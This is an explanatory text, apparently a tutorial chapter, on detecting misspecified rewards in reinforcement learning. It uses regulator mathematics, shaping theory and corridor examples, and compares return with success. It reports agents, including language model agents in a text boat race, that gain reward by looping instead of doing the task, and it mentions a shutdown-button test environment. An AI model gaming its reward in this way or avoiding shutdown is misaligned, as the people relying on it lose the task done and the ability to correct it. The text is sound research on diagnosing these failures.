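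The range of the reward is enough to put bounds on the return. *Optimal value function of shifted rewards* (2020) notes that if every reward equals c, the discounted return is c/(1 − γ). The return must therefore lie between the smallest and largest rewards, each divided by 1 − γ, provided that the episode never ends or that zero lies within the reward range. For cart-pole with γ = 0.99, no state can have a value above 100, so a network that predicts a return of 150 is wrong. For the pendulum, the bounds are −1,627 and 0. These bounds are too wide to be of much use in judging a policy, but a return outside them suggests an error in the logging or the code.

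### A system with an exact answer

The linear-quadratic regulator, a standard problem in control theory, has an exact solution. In its simplest form the state x is the distance from a target, the action u is a push, and

next state = x + u

cost per step = x² + r·u²

The reward is the negative of the cost, and r is the weight on effort. There is no discounting and no time limit. Bertsekas (2024), in *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, solves a slightly more general version of this problem in a few lines.

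Suppose the optimal total cost from x is P·x² for some number P. The Bellman equation is then

P·x² = minimum over u of [x² + r·u² + P·(x + u)²]

Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives u = −P/(r + P)·x. The best push is a fixed fraction of the distance, which engineers call the gain. Substituting it back gives P = 1 + rP/(r + P), or P² − P − r = 0, and so

P = (1 + √(1 + 4r))/2

For r = 1, P is 1.618 and the gain is 0.618, so each step leaves 38.2% of the distance to zero. The optimal cost is 1.618 from x = 1 and 161.8 from x = 10.

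The cost of any other fixed gain k between 0 and 2 is also easy to find. The state shrinks by the factor 1 − k at each step, so the costs form a geometric series that adds up to

(1 + r·k²)/(1 − (1 − k)²) · x²

With r = 1 and a gain of 0.3, the cost is 1.09/0.51 = 2.137 times x². The shortfall is 0.519x², which is 0.005 from x = 0.1 and 51.9 from x = 10. Because the controller has the same fault everywhere, its cost is 32% above the optimal cost from every start, but a plot of the shortfall would make it look fine near the target and bad far away. Dividing the shortfall by the optimal cost shows the constant 32% excess.

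Dynamic programming gives the same answer. Starting from zero, successive passes estimate P as 1, 1.5, 1.6, 1.615 and 1.618. The estimate after n passes is the optimal cost coefficient for an n-step episode. Costs are never negative, so a longer episode can't have a lower optimal cost, and each estimate is a lower bound on P. *Lecture Notes on Control System Theory and Design* (2020) uses the same argument for systems in continuous time.

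Any working controller gives an upper bound on P, and the controller with a gain of 0.3 gives 2.137. A standard improvement step tightens this bound by choosing the best push now, assuming the old controller takes over afterwards. The step raises the gain to 0.681 and lowers the cost to 1.630x². Three passes of dynamic programming and one improvement step therefore place P between 1.6 and 1.630. A tester can use the same approach where no formula exists, and if the bounds are close together, only a small shortfall can go unexplained.

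For systems with several variables, P becomes a matrix. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes how to calculate it backwards from the end of the episode, and under standard conditions it converges to a fixed matrix. Nonlinear systems such as the pendulum need an approximation. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, replaces the dynamics with a linear approximation accurate close to a planned motion. For the pendulum, this could give expected returns near the upright position, but not for the swing-up.

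### A wrong weight can leave the shape intact

Now suppose the designer wanted r = 1 but wrote r = 100. A unit error could do this, since measuring the push in units a tenth of the size multiplies u² by 100. The optimal policy for the written reward is much more timid:

| | Optimal, r = 1 | Gain 0.3, r = 1 | Optimal, r = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | 0.618 | 0.3 | 0.095 |
| Total cost divided by x² | 1.618 | 2.137 | 10.51 |
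| Distance left after one step | 38% | 70% | 90% |
| Steps to get within 5% of the starting distance | 4 | 9 | 30 |

The profile for r = 100 is still a perfect quadratic, and the policy has no shortfall under the written reward. The shape doesn't show that the controller takes 30 steps to do a task that could be done in four.

The height of the profile doesn't help either, because two rewards can have practically the same optimal profile and produce very different behaviour. As Lee points out, multiplying all the weights by the same number multiplies the optimal value but leaves the policy unchanged. If the designer had written 6.5x² + 6.5u², the optimal cost would be 10.52x², which is indistinguishable from 10.51x² on a plot, but the controller would settle in four steps.

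The damage appears only under the intended cost. With r = 1, the timid controller has a cost of 5.57x², 3.4 times the optimum. A designer who could write down the intended cost would probably have used it, so the evidence usually comes from a separate success measure such as settling time.

Leaving a variable out of the reward has a more extreme effect. Lee gives an example with two state variables, where the first grows exponentially if left alone and the cost depends only on the second and on the control effort. If the second variable starts at zero, the best policy is to do nothing, which has zero cost even as the first variable grows without limit. The optimal profile is flat along the first variable because the reward doesn't depend on it. Similarly, the cart in the swing-up task ran off its track because the reward didn't include the cart's position. If the designer thinks a start variable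 should matter but the expected profile doesn't depend on it, the reward formula is worth rechecking.

### Getting the comparison right

An expected profile has to account for limits on the agent's actions. With r = 1 again, but the push limited to at most 1 in either direction, the best policy from x = 10 pushes at full strength for nine steps and then switches to the usual gain. Its cost is 394.6, compared with 161.8 without the limit. Close to the target, the limit makes no difference. A tester who used the formula without the limit would see a gap that grows with distance and might blame the training or the reward, even though the policy is optimal.

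The time limit also affects the best achievable cost, which is 7.9x² over ten steps with r = 100. If the tester measured ten-step episodes and compared them with 10.51x², the policy would seem to beat the optimum by a quarter. When a measured return is better than the optimal value by more than the sampling error, the calculation and the measurement must refer to different problems. They usually differ in the time limit, the discount or the action limits, but the agent may also have found a simulator bug that the calculation leaves out.

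Random disturbances raise the expected cost from every start by the same amount in this system. If each step adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the expected cost rises by about 1.618 × 0.01 per step, or 3.2 over 200 steps. This increase is twice the original cost from x = 1 but barely noticeable from x = 10. In other systems the expected profile may not be smooth, because chaotic dynamics can make neighbouring starts have very different returns.

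### What shaping does to a profile

Designers often add bonuses to a reward to speed up learning, but this can go wrong. In Klassen's example, a cyclist loses 1 point per step on the way to a goal, and the designer adds 3 points for each step in the right direction. The cyclist now gains 2 points for a step forward and loses 1 for a step back, so it can keep gaining a point on every round trip. Klassen quotes a 1998 study by Randløv and Alstrøm in which this happened. Their agent earned reward for driving towards the goal and lost nothing for driving away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

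*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) gives the form a bonus must take to avoid this. The designer chooses a potential Φ(s), which is a function of the state, and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to each reward. If γ = 1 and the cyclist's potential rises by 3 at each position, a step back loses the 3 points that the step forward gained. The paper also shows that, without further assumptions about the task, no other kind of bonus is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies.

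The effect on the return follows from writing out the bonuses. Over three steps, they add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Everything in the middle cancels. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, give the general result for an episode of T steps:

shaped return = original return + γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The term for the final state is zero if terminal states have zero potential. In episodes that never end, it vanishes if γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. In either case, shaping subtracts the start state's potential from the return of every policy.

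*Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the change as "a constant". The change is the same for every policy, so shaping doesn't alter which policies are optimal, but it differs between start states. Since a return profile compares start states, shaping can change it completely. The corridor shows this with two potentials. One is ten times the cell number and the other is the optimal value v*, and both are zero at the doors.

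| Start | Nearest door, no shaping | Nearest door, Φ = 10 × cell | Nearest door, Φ = v* | Always left, Φ = v* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 1 | −1 | −11 | 0 | 0 |
| Cell 2 | −1.9 | −21.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Cell 3 | −1.9 | −31.9 | 0 | −0.81 |
| Cell 4 | −1 | −41 | 0 | −2.439 |

"Nearest door" is optimal in every case. Its profile slopes steeply with the first potential, which makes the right-hand side of the corridor seem a much worse place to start, and is flat at zero with the second. A designer can give the optimal policy any other profile g by choosing the potential v* − g.

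Using v* as the potential requires solving the task first, but Klassen mentions approximating it as a way to find a good potential. A well-shaped reward may therefore have a nearly flat profile, but so can a bad one. In the version of the corridor where the left-hand door is off limits but the reward doesn't reflect this, the same potential makes the optimal profile flat at zero. So whether a profile is flat or sloped is not, by itself, evidence about the reward.

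The last column of the table is the shortfall of "always left" with its sign reversed. Shaping moves the optimal value and the policy's return by the same amount, so their difference stays the same. The relative shortfall does change, because it divides by the shaped optimal value, which is zero when Φ = v*. To get a measure that neither shaping nor rescaling affects, a tester can divide the policy's shortfall by that of a fixed baseline, such as random actions, from the same start. This works wherever the baseline's shortfall isn't zero.

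Skalse and Abate (2023) show in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, with finitely many states, all reachable, two rewards rank all policies in the same order if and only if one can be turned into the other using only potential-based shaping, multiplication by a positive number, and moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing its expected reward. The first two alone can give an optimal profile almost any shape and scale without changing how policies rank. Rewards that rank policies differently can also have nearly identical optimal profiles, as in the regulator example with r = 100.

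Shaping can introduce a fault if the potential of a terminal state isn't zero. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each step subtracts the potential added by the step before, but no step follows the last one to subtract the potential it added. Suppose the left-hand door of the corridor has a potential of 5 by mistake. Leaving through it after four steps then adds 0.9⁴ × 5 = 3.28 to the return. Before subtracting the start's potential, the long walk left from cell 4 is now worth −0.16 and the single step right is still worth −1, so the optimal policy under the shaped reward becomes "always left". Under the original reward, this policy has a shortfall from cells 3 and 4, which reveals the mistake.

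Measurement can introduce a similar problem even when the shaping is right. The bonuses cancel only if testers sum the rewards with the same discount as in the bonus, but they often report undiscounted totals. With γ = 0.99, an agent that stays in a state with a potential of −10 collects a bonus of 0.1 per step, or 20 points over 200 steps. Time limits also leave part of the bonus uncancelled if they stop an episode in a state with a non-zero potential. The easiest solution is to log the original reward separately and build the profile from that.

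### When the cost-to-go must fall

Besides predicting the return from each start, theory sometimes predicts how the remaining cost should change during an episode. Let V(x) be the total cost that a policy will incur from x onwards, its cost-to-go. Without a discount or randomness,

V(x) = cost of this step + V(next state)

If the cost is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and the total is finite, V must fall at every step until the state reaches the target. In control theory, a function that is zero at the target, positive elsewhere and decreasing along every path is called a Lyapunov function. Engineers use these functions to prove that a system settles, much as a marble slowed by friction comes to rest because it keeps losing energy. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) uses value functions in this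 way.

For the regulator with r = 1, one optimal step from x = 1 leads to x = 0.382. The cost-to-go falls from 1.618 to 0.236, a drop of 1.382. The cost of the step is 1² + 0.618², which is also 1.382.

The cost-to-go has to come from somewhere other than the recorded episode, such as the policy's own profile measured from fresh starts. The sum of an episode's remaining costs always declines when the costs are positive, so seeing it decline would prove nothing. In the profile, the measured cost from x should equal the cost of one step plus the measured cost from the next state, within sampling error. If it doesn't, something other than the current state affects the outcome, such as the time remaining or a variable missing from the start description.

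The optimal cost-to-go is more useful because it shows where in an episode a policy does worse than the optimal one. Under an optimal policy, it falls by exactly the cost of each step. Under a worse policy, it falls by less and may even rise. With a gain of 0.3, the first step from x = 1 costs 1.09, but the optimal cost-to-go falls only from 1.618 to 0.793. The difference, 0.265, is the loss from that action. These losses add up to 0.519 over the whole episode, which is the full shortfall. In a pendulum episode, the same calculation could show whether the policy lost return during the swing-up or while balancing.

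This check doesn't apply to every reward. Cart-pole gives 1 point per step, so the remaining return falls as the episode nears its time limit, however well the agent balances the pole. A reward with a bonus at the goal gives higher values to states nearer the goal, but the argument above doesn't cover it because it covers only penalties. The penalty may also never reach zero. Lee points out that a robot arm usually needs some torque to hold a position against gravity, so if the reward penalizes all torque, the total penalty keeps growing after the arm has arrived.

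The rule can fail when costs are discounted. Suppose a system drifts away from the target by 2% per step, so that the next state is 1.02x + u, with a cost of x² + 1,000u² and γ = 0.9. The optimal policy has a discounted cost of 13.4x², which is again exactly quadratic, but it pushes so weakly that the state still grows by 0.8% per step. The total stays finite because the discount shrinks the later costs faster than they grow. Without the discount, the optimal policy would bring the state back to the target. A finite discounted return therefore doesn't guarantee that the agent reaches its goal.

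The undiscounted cost can provide that guarantee. In *Learning Maximal Lyapunov Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Controllers*, Tariq, Barreau and Akhtar (2026) study trained policies that turn or move a rigid body to a target pose. They sum the squared distance to the target over all future steps. This sum is finite from exactly those starts that lead to the target, provided that the policy keeps the body at the target once it is there and that small deviations die out exponentially.

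Lengthening the episode gives a rough version of this test. The total cost soon stops growing if the policy reaches the target from a given start, but may grow in proportion to the number of steps if it never does. It grows this way under the pendulum formula that left the rod hanging, because each step in that position adds the same cost.

Trained policies often fail the first condition by a small margin. Tariq and colleagues note that training doesn't force the policy to output zero action at the target, so the body can come to rest slightly to one side and accumulate a small cost indefinitely. They correct this by subtracting the policy's output at the target from all its actions. Without this correction, a cost-to-go that stops falling near the target may indicate only a small offset.

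Checking for a decrease on a grid also becomes difficult close to the target. Berkenkamp and colleagues require the decrease at each grid point to exceed a margin, to ensure that V also decreases between grid points. For the optimal regulator with r = 1, V falls by 1.382x² in one step. Between x = −1 and x = 1, this drop changes by at most 2.764 per unit of distance. If every state is within 0.01 of a grid point, the margin is 0.0276, and the check succeeds only where |x| is above 0.14. Closer to the target, V still falls, but by less than the margin. A finer grid shrinks the region where the check fails but doesn't eliminate it, so Tariq and colleagues use a linear approximation to the dynamics there.

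Some bad starts are unavoidable. Tariq and colleagues prove that when a continuous policy controls a body's orientation and the target is stable in the sense above, the body also stays put in at least one other orientation. The policy can't reach the target from there, whatever reward it trained on. Such a policy should therefore be expected to fail from at least one start, and finding that failure is no evidence against the reward.

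## Comparing return with success from each start state

Since a policy can exploit a wrong reward without any shortfall in return, the tester has to check its returns against a success measure. In the boat race, a small grid world from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), the agent can earn the same return whether or not it does the task. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) describes the environment as a square track around a wall, with clockwise arrows on four of its tiles. Every step loses 1 point, and entering an arrow tile in the arrow's direction earns 3. A lap takes eight steps and crosses all four arrows, so it earns 12 − 8 = 4 points, or half a point per step. Stepping on and off a single arrow tile earns 3 − 2 = 1 point every two steps, which is also half a point per step.

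The environment also keeps a score that the agent never sees. This score rises with each clockwise move and falls with each anticlockwise one, so laps raise it, while the on-and-off loop leaves it at zero. According to the 2026 paper, an agent trained only on the visible reward finds the loop by itself.

### Defining success without the reward

Leike and colleagues call the hidden score a performance function. Adalat and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, use a similar measure to compare agents trained on three different rewards for the same task. The returns had different scales, so comparing them would have meant little. The researchers instead scored each episode from 0 to 1 at its last step, however it ended, and hid the score from the agent.

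The tester should compute success from the logged states and settle its definition before looking at any returns. For the pendulum, success might mean that the rod stays within 10° of upright for the last 50 steps. The measure should also not rely on the same signals as the reward. If the simulator wrongly reports that a car has reached the goal, and both the reward and the success measure use this report, both will be wrong.

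A careless definition of success can change the task. Adalat and Belardinelli's cart-pole score averages two parts, one for keeping the pole upright and one for moving the cart to position 2, so a policy that balances the pole perfectly in the middle of the track scores only 50%. Agents with the standard reward averaged 44.67% over the course of training, but this doesn't by itself show that they did poorly at the standard task, which doesn't require moving the cart to a target position.

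### A corridor with a marker that pays too much

In a longer corridor than the earlier one, an agent can earn a high return without succeeding. The cells run from 0 to 10, and the designer wants the agent to reach cell 10. Entering that cell earns 10 points and ends the episode. To help agents that start at the left end, the designer also gives 2 points for entering cell 3, but forgets to limit this to once per episode. All other steps earn nothing, a step left from cell 0 leaves the agent where it is, and γ is 0.9.

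An agent can enter cell 3, step out and step back in for as long as it likes. Each round trip takes two steps, which discounts the next reward by 0.9² = 0.81. Counted from the moment of entry, the loop is worth

2 + 0.81 × 2 + 0.81² × 2 + … = 2/(1 − 0.81) = 10.53

This is more than the reward for reaching the goal, but the better choice also depends on how far the agent has to walk. From a cell s to the right of the marker, walking to cell 3 and looping is worth 0.9^(s − 4) × 10.53, while walking to the goal is worth 0.9^(9 − s) × 10. Looping is better from cell 6 (8.53 against 7.29), and the goal is better from cell 7 (8.10 against 7.67). The optimal policy therefore reaches the goal from cells 7 to 9 and loops forever from cells 0 to 6.

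| Start cell | Optimal return, written reward | Reaches the goal? | Return for walking straight to the goal, written reward | Optimal return, goal reward only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.53 | No | 5.49 | 3.87 |
| 1 | 9.47 | No | 6.10 | 4.30 |
| 2 | 10.53 | No | 6.78 | 4.78 |
| 3 | 9.47 | No | 5.31 | 5.31 |
| 4 | 10.53 | No | 5.90 | 5.90 |
| 5 | 9.47 | No | 6.56 | 6.56 |
| 6 | 8.53 | No | 7.29 | 7.29 |
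| 7 | 8.10 | Yes | 8.10 | 8.10 |
| 8 | 9.00 | Yes | 9.00 | 9.00 |
| 9 | 10.00 | Yes | 10.00 | 10.00 |

With the goal reward alone, the profile rises steadily towards the goal. With the written reward, it peaks on either side of the marker and dips at cell 7, the first start from which the agent succeeds. This shape is a reason to look at the marker, but only the success column shows that the agent isn't doing the task.

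The average return is misleading here. If all ten starts are equally likely, the optimal policy averages 9.36 and succeeds 30% of the time. Walking straight to the goal always succeeds but averages only 7.06.

Training only from cells 7 to 9 hides the fault. The optimal policy reaches the goal from all three, with an average return of 9.03, so both measures look good. Testing the same policy from every cell would raise its average return and cut its success rate from 100% to 30%. Even a wider test might not reveal the problem if the agent is a neural network that has learned to go right, because it would reach the goal from every cell. The fault would then appear only if a later agent found the loop.

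### How large the marker reward can be

Now let the marker reward be m instead of 2, so that the loop is worth m/0.19 at each entry. The critical decision is at cell 4, where the agent can step back into cell 3 or walk on to the goal, which is worth 10 × 0.9⁵ = 5.90. Agents that start in cells 0 to 3 face the same choice after they have passed the marker. The loop is worse if

m/0.19 < 5.90, or m < 1.12

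Below a marker reward of about 1.12, the optimal policy reaches the goal from every start. Above it, the agent loops if it starts in cells 0 to 4. It also loops from cell 5 above 1.39, cell 6 above 1.71, cell 7 above 2.11, cell 8 above 2.61 and cell 9 above 3.22. Between 1.12 and 3.22, the reward produces the intended behaviour from only some start cells.

Giving the marker's reward only once per episode would stop the loop, provided the agent can observe whether it has already collected the reward. The optimal policy would then reach the goal from every cell, but it would still take a detour from cells 3 and 4. From cell 4, stepping back for the 2 points and then walking to the goal is worth 6.78, compared with 5.90 for going straight there. A success measure that checks only for arrival would miss the detour, so it helps to record the number of steps as well.

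### Plotting and ranking the two measures

The simplest diagnostic is a scatter plot of return against success rate, with one point per start state. Points with high return but low success are worth investigating, and the corridor has seven of them. If a start has low return but high success, that usually means only that the start is hard.

A rank correlation reduces the plot to one number. Kendall's tau-b compares every pair of starts:

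τ = (P − Q)/√((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs with the same order by return as by success, and Q is the number with opposite orders. X counts pairs that tie only in return, and Y counts pairs that tie only in success. In the corridor, three starts succeed and seven fail, which makes 21 pairs with different outcomes. The successful start has the higher return in 7 of them and the lower return in 14. Another 19 pairs tie only in success, so τ = −7/√(21 × 40) = −0.24.

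This number is hard to interpret because potential-based shaping can change it without changing the optimal policy. A potential of ten times the cell number, with zero at the goal, subtracts more from the return of starts further right and moves τ to −0.68. Reversing the sign of the potential moves τ to +0.68. If the policy succeeds from every start, τ is undefined.

It is safer to compare good and bad behaviour from the same start, because shaping then changes both returns by the same amount. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh et al., 2025) proves a general version of this for tasks without a time limit: shaping is guaranteed to preserve the ranking of two sets of episodes if and only if both have the same start distribution. The tester can get episodes with different outcomes from earlier checkpoints, other training seeds or a simple hand-written policy. From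 cells 0 to 6 of the corridor, looping earns more than walking straight to the goal, so the written reward ranks failure above success. From cells 7 to 9, it ranks them correctly.

The successful episode in this comparison should be an efficient one, because a failure can earn a higher return than an inefficient success even when the optimal policy succeeds. For example, with a harmless marker reward of 1, looping from cell 4 returns 5.26. Going straight to the goal returns 5.90, but wasting two steps on the way lowers that to 4.78.

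Muslimani and colleagues' Trajectory Alignment Coefficient uses tau-b to compare the reward's ranking of episodes with a person's ranking. In their driving example, a safe trip returns 10, staying parked returns 0 and a crash returns −50. A car that crashes on one trip in ten averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so it ranks above a parked car. Suppose a person prefers the parked car but otherwise ranks the four options in the same order as the reward. Five of the six pairs then match and τ is 0.67, which seems fairly good, but the one disagreement is about whether an unsafe car should drive at all.

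*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) uses the scatter plot and this coefficient to assess learned rewards against the simulator's own reward. Its method scored 0.72 on a walking task and 0.63 on a humanoid standing task, the highest of the five methods on both. On a running task it scored 0.60, while the best alternative scored 0.88. These figures cover only episodes from training, so they don't show how the rewards would rank behaviour that the agents never tried.

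### Flags for high return with low success

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, tested automatic warnings with fixed thresholds. A language model wrote extra rewards for small grid worlds in which success itself earns a reward but is hard to find by chance. An agent trained on each reward for a trial run of 500 episodes, and a program then checked for three problems:

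| Warning | Condition |
|---|---|
| High return, low success | Mean return above 0.5 and success rate below 0.2 |
| Extra reward too weak | Mean return below 0.1 and success rate below 0.1 |
| Learning has stalled | Success rate between 0.1 and 0.7, more than 1,000 episodes, improvement below 0.05 |

The language model received any warnings and revised its reward up to three times. In one task, the agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. One reward for this task gave 0.02 for every step forward, so 25 of these steps were enough to reach the 0.5 threshold. The agent walked in circles and succeeded in only about 5% of episodes.

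With no extra reward, agents succeeded in 2.3% of episodes in this task. The model's first rewards raised this to 58.3%, and the revised rewards raised it to 97.6%. The warnings may have contributed little to the improvement, though. When the model received the trial results and general advice about common mistakes, but no warnings, the success rate was 87.6%, and ten runs were too few to distinguish this rate from 97.6%.

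Wang and colleagues also report false positives. In a second task, KeyCorridor, removing the high-return warning raised success from 71% to 100%, and they take this as a sign that the warning had caused unnecessary revisions. The evidence is weak because each figure comes from three runs. Removing the warning about stalled learning lowered success from 71% to 18%, but that warning requires more than 1,000 episodes and each trial had only 500. Its removal could not have caused the 53-point drop, so the 29-point rise may also be due to chance.

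False positives are more clearly a problem in the running and hopping tasks. These tasks have no definition of success, so the program recorded a success rate of zero even though mean returns were around 2,000. The warning therefore appeared after every trial, and the language model responded by removing useful parts of the reward. Wang and colleagues replaced the warning with a check for falling or stagnant returns, which stopped the false alarms but did not reliably improve performance.

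No return threshold worked best in every task. Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 1.0 increased mean success in the key-and-door task from 80% to 99% but lowered it in KeyCorridor from 74% to 48%, with wide variation between runs. A fixed threshold also depends on the reward scale, since multiplying every reward by ten could trigger the warning without changing the best policy.

Partial progress can also cause false alarms. One of their revised rewards gave bonuses of 0.5 each for the key and the door. An agent that has learned those two steps but not the last one earns about 1 and triggers the warning, although it may only need more training.

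A better rule would flag a start if the policy under test usually fails from there but earns a higher return than an efficient successful policy from the same start. In the corridor, this rule flags only cells 0 to 6, and neither shaping nor rescaling affects it. However, it requires at least one example of success from each start.

### Experiments with known proxy and true rewards

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied agents that optimise a flawed reward when the intended reward is also known. They built nine flawed rewards, or proxies, across simulations of traffic, COVID policy, blood glucose control and the video game *Riverraid*. Some proxies gave the right goals the wrong weights, some measured a goal in the wrong way, and one measured a goal in only part of the environment. The researchers trained agents on each proxy, mainly varying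 the size of the neural network, and scored them on both the proxy and the intended reward.

Five of the nine proxies led to a fall in the true reward. In four of the five, the fall was sudden and came with a qualitative change in behaviour at a certain network size. In one traffic task, the intended goal was a short average commute, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks let a car merge onto the highway, but larger ones stopped it on the ramp so that the more numerous cars already on the highway didn't have to slow down. This raised the average speed, but it also raised the average commute time because the stopped car never reached its destination.

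They also measured the correlation between proxy and true reward over 30 episodes, once early in training and once at the checkpoint with the highest proxy reward. The correlation was usually positive, even for some proxies that agents went on to exploit, but it was lower at the later checkpoint. This pattern may arise as it does in the corridor, where an untrained agent wandering from cell 0 must pass the marker to reach the goal, so marker rewards and success tend to occur together until the agent discovers the loop. A positive correlation early in training is therefore poor evidence that a reward will stay reliable under further optimisation.

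Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, looked for the same gap in language models by giving them a text version of the boat race without explaining the goal or the rewards. Over 50 steps, Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and averaged a hidden score of 48.4 and a visible reward of 24.1. GPT-5-mini averaged 12.7 and 9.4, and in the episode they describe, it ended up stepping on and off one arrow tile. Its visible reward was also low, so its low hidden score was partly due to poor play and not just to successfully exploiting the reward. When they trained smaller models with reinforcement learning on this and similar tasks, the visible reward rose but the hidden score did not improve and sometimes fell.

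### Rewards that suit one algorithm or discount

A low success rate may also depend on the learning algorithm. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) call a reward overfitted if it beats an alternative in the settings where the designer tested it but does worse across a wider range of algorithms, settings and environments. They measured performance with a separate task score.

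Their test task is a grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and its score is the number of steps out of 200 on which it isn't hungry. They tried 5,196 rewards, each assigning a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They trained ten agents on each reward in each setting with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action.

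Changing the discount almost completely reshuffled the ranking of the rewards. Tau-b was 0.07 between discounts of 0.99 and 0.8, and 0.04 between 0.99 and 0.5. Between two learning rates, it was 0.11. Comparing four algorithms on a smaller set of 107 rewards gave six pairwise correlations, ranging from −0.08 to 0.25. Noise may account for part of this, since random differences between agents can reorder rewards that are about equally good. But the differences in the most extreme cases remained after many more runs. With one reward, agents were free of hunger on about 2 to 10 of the 200 steps at a discount of 0.99, and on about 43 to 51 at 0.8.

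Booth and colleagues also asked 30 people with reinforcement-learning experience to design a reward for this task. They used dynamic programming to find the best policy for each reward, so poor learning could not affect the outcome. Of the 30 rewards, 25 led to the intended behaviour when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners. One participant gave 1 point per step for being neither hungry nor thirsty and 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty. With the food far away, the best policy under this reward was to stay near the water and remain hungry. As in the corridor, distance determined whether the fault appeared, and moving the corridor's goal could have a similar effect.

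The most common cause was that participants rated how good each state was without considering how the rewards would add up over time. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts, 15 had overfitted it. This figure depends on a generous criterion, which counts anyone who had tried another reward that averaged four more steps without hunger per episode with at least one of three standard algorithms.

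The discount also affects which starts fail in the corridor. With γ = 0.8, the optimal policy reaches the goal from cells 6 to 9, and with γ = 0.9 only from cells 7 to 9. With γ = 0.93 or above, it loops from every cell. A tester can therefore repeat the comparison with a second discount and a second algorithm. If success changes with the algorithm but not with the optimal policy, the reward may be correct but hard to learn from.

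Muslimani and colleagues later used the same food-and-water task to test whether their coefficient helps people choose between rewards. The 11 practitioners in their study chose rewards that produced good policies 41% more often when they saw the coefficient than when they saw only the reward functions. The result is encouraging, but the sample was small and the task was simple.

### When the success measure is in doubt

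Booth and colleagues acknowledge that their approach depends on a true measure of performance, which is often hard to specify. In some tasks, people may disagree about what it should be. In their glucose experiment, Pan and colleagues treat the patient's health risk as the proxy and the cost of treatment, including emergency visits, as the true reward. They justify this from the point of view of a patient who can't afford much insulin, but a doctor might reverse the two, and the agent would then be right to spend more on insulin.

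An agent can also score well on a success measure for the wrong reason. In another of Leike and colleagues' environments, the agent crosses a tile that may shut it down, and a button elsewhere disables the shutdown. The hidden score is meant to favour agents that leave the button alone. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41.3, close to the maximum, but in its reasoning it misidentified the shutdown tile as an object to collect. Çağatan and Zhao found this only by reading individual episodes. The model might behave differently if it correctly identified what the tile did.

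Even the corridor's simple arrival test has a loophole. An agent that starts in cell 4, loops 20 times and then walks to the goal arrives after 46 steps. Its return is 10.46, within 1% of the optimum, and the episode counts as a success if the time limit is 100 steps. Requiring arrival within 20 steps would exclude this behaviour and still allow plenty of time from every start.

If the right definition of success is uncertain, the tester can apply several plausible ones. Starts that fail under all of them are the strongest evidence against the policy. Episodes on which the definitions disagree are worth watching, because they may reveal a fault in one of the definitions. If nobody can write a formula for success, a person can rank a few episodes from the same start, as in Muslimani and colleagues' method.

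Recognising a particular exploit may also be easier than defining success. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes how to add known exploits to test environments so that a program can detect with certainty whether an agent uses them. In the corridor, the program would count repeated entries into cell 3. This approach can't rule out exploits that the designers didn't plant.

Another option is to compare the policy with one that people have judged acceptable. Pan and colleagues tested three detectors that measure how differently the two policies would act in the same states. None was reliable across all five of their test sets. On the COVID task, the best detector ranked a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one 88% of the time, while another did so 45% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Each test set contained only 10 to 23 policies, so these percentages are rough.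 A policy may also differ from the acceptable one because it is better, so a large difference is only a reason to inspect its behaviour.

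## Telling a wrong reward from a poorly learned policy

An agent can fail because its reward is wrong or because it hasn't learned to maximise a good one, and the two faults need different repairs. Telling them apart requires both the return and the success measure. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) examined eight papers whose rewards for self-driving cars included bonuses for particular behaviours, such as staying near the centre of the lane. Only three reported the return. Readers of the other five can see how well the cars drove, but can't tell how much of the bad driving came from the reward and how much from poor optimisation.

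### Reading shortfall and success together

| | Policy succeeds from this start | Policy fails from this start |
|---|---|---|
| Small shortfall | No sign of a fault here | The reward or the setup is probably wrong |
| Large shortfall | The policy is inefficient, or the reward favours an exploit that the policy hasn't found | The policy has probably learned badly, and the reward is still untested |

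If a policy fails at the intended task but already earns almost as much reward as any policy could, more training under the same reward is unlikely to help. The designer has to change the reward or another part of the setup, such as the discount.

When a policy fails with a large shortfall, it earns much less return than it could have. The usual cause is poor learning, although a missing observation can have the same effect. The failure doesn't show whether the reward is right, because nobody has seen what a policy that optimises that reward well would do. The reward may also be wrong, in which case a better-trained policy will still fail, but in a different way.

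When an agent reaches the goal with a large shortfall in return, the reward may be wrong, so it is worth finding out what behaviour would have earned the missing return. In the corridor where the marker's reward is too large, for example, an agent that always walks right reaches the goal from cell 0 with a shortfall of 3.04, because looping around the marker earns more.

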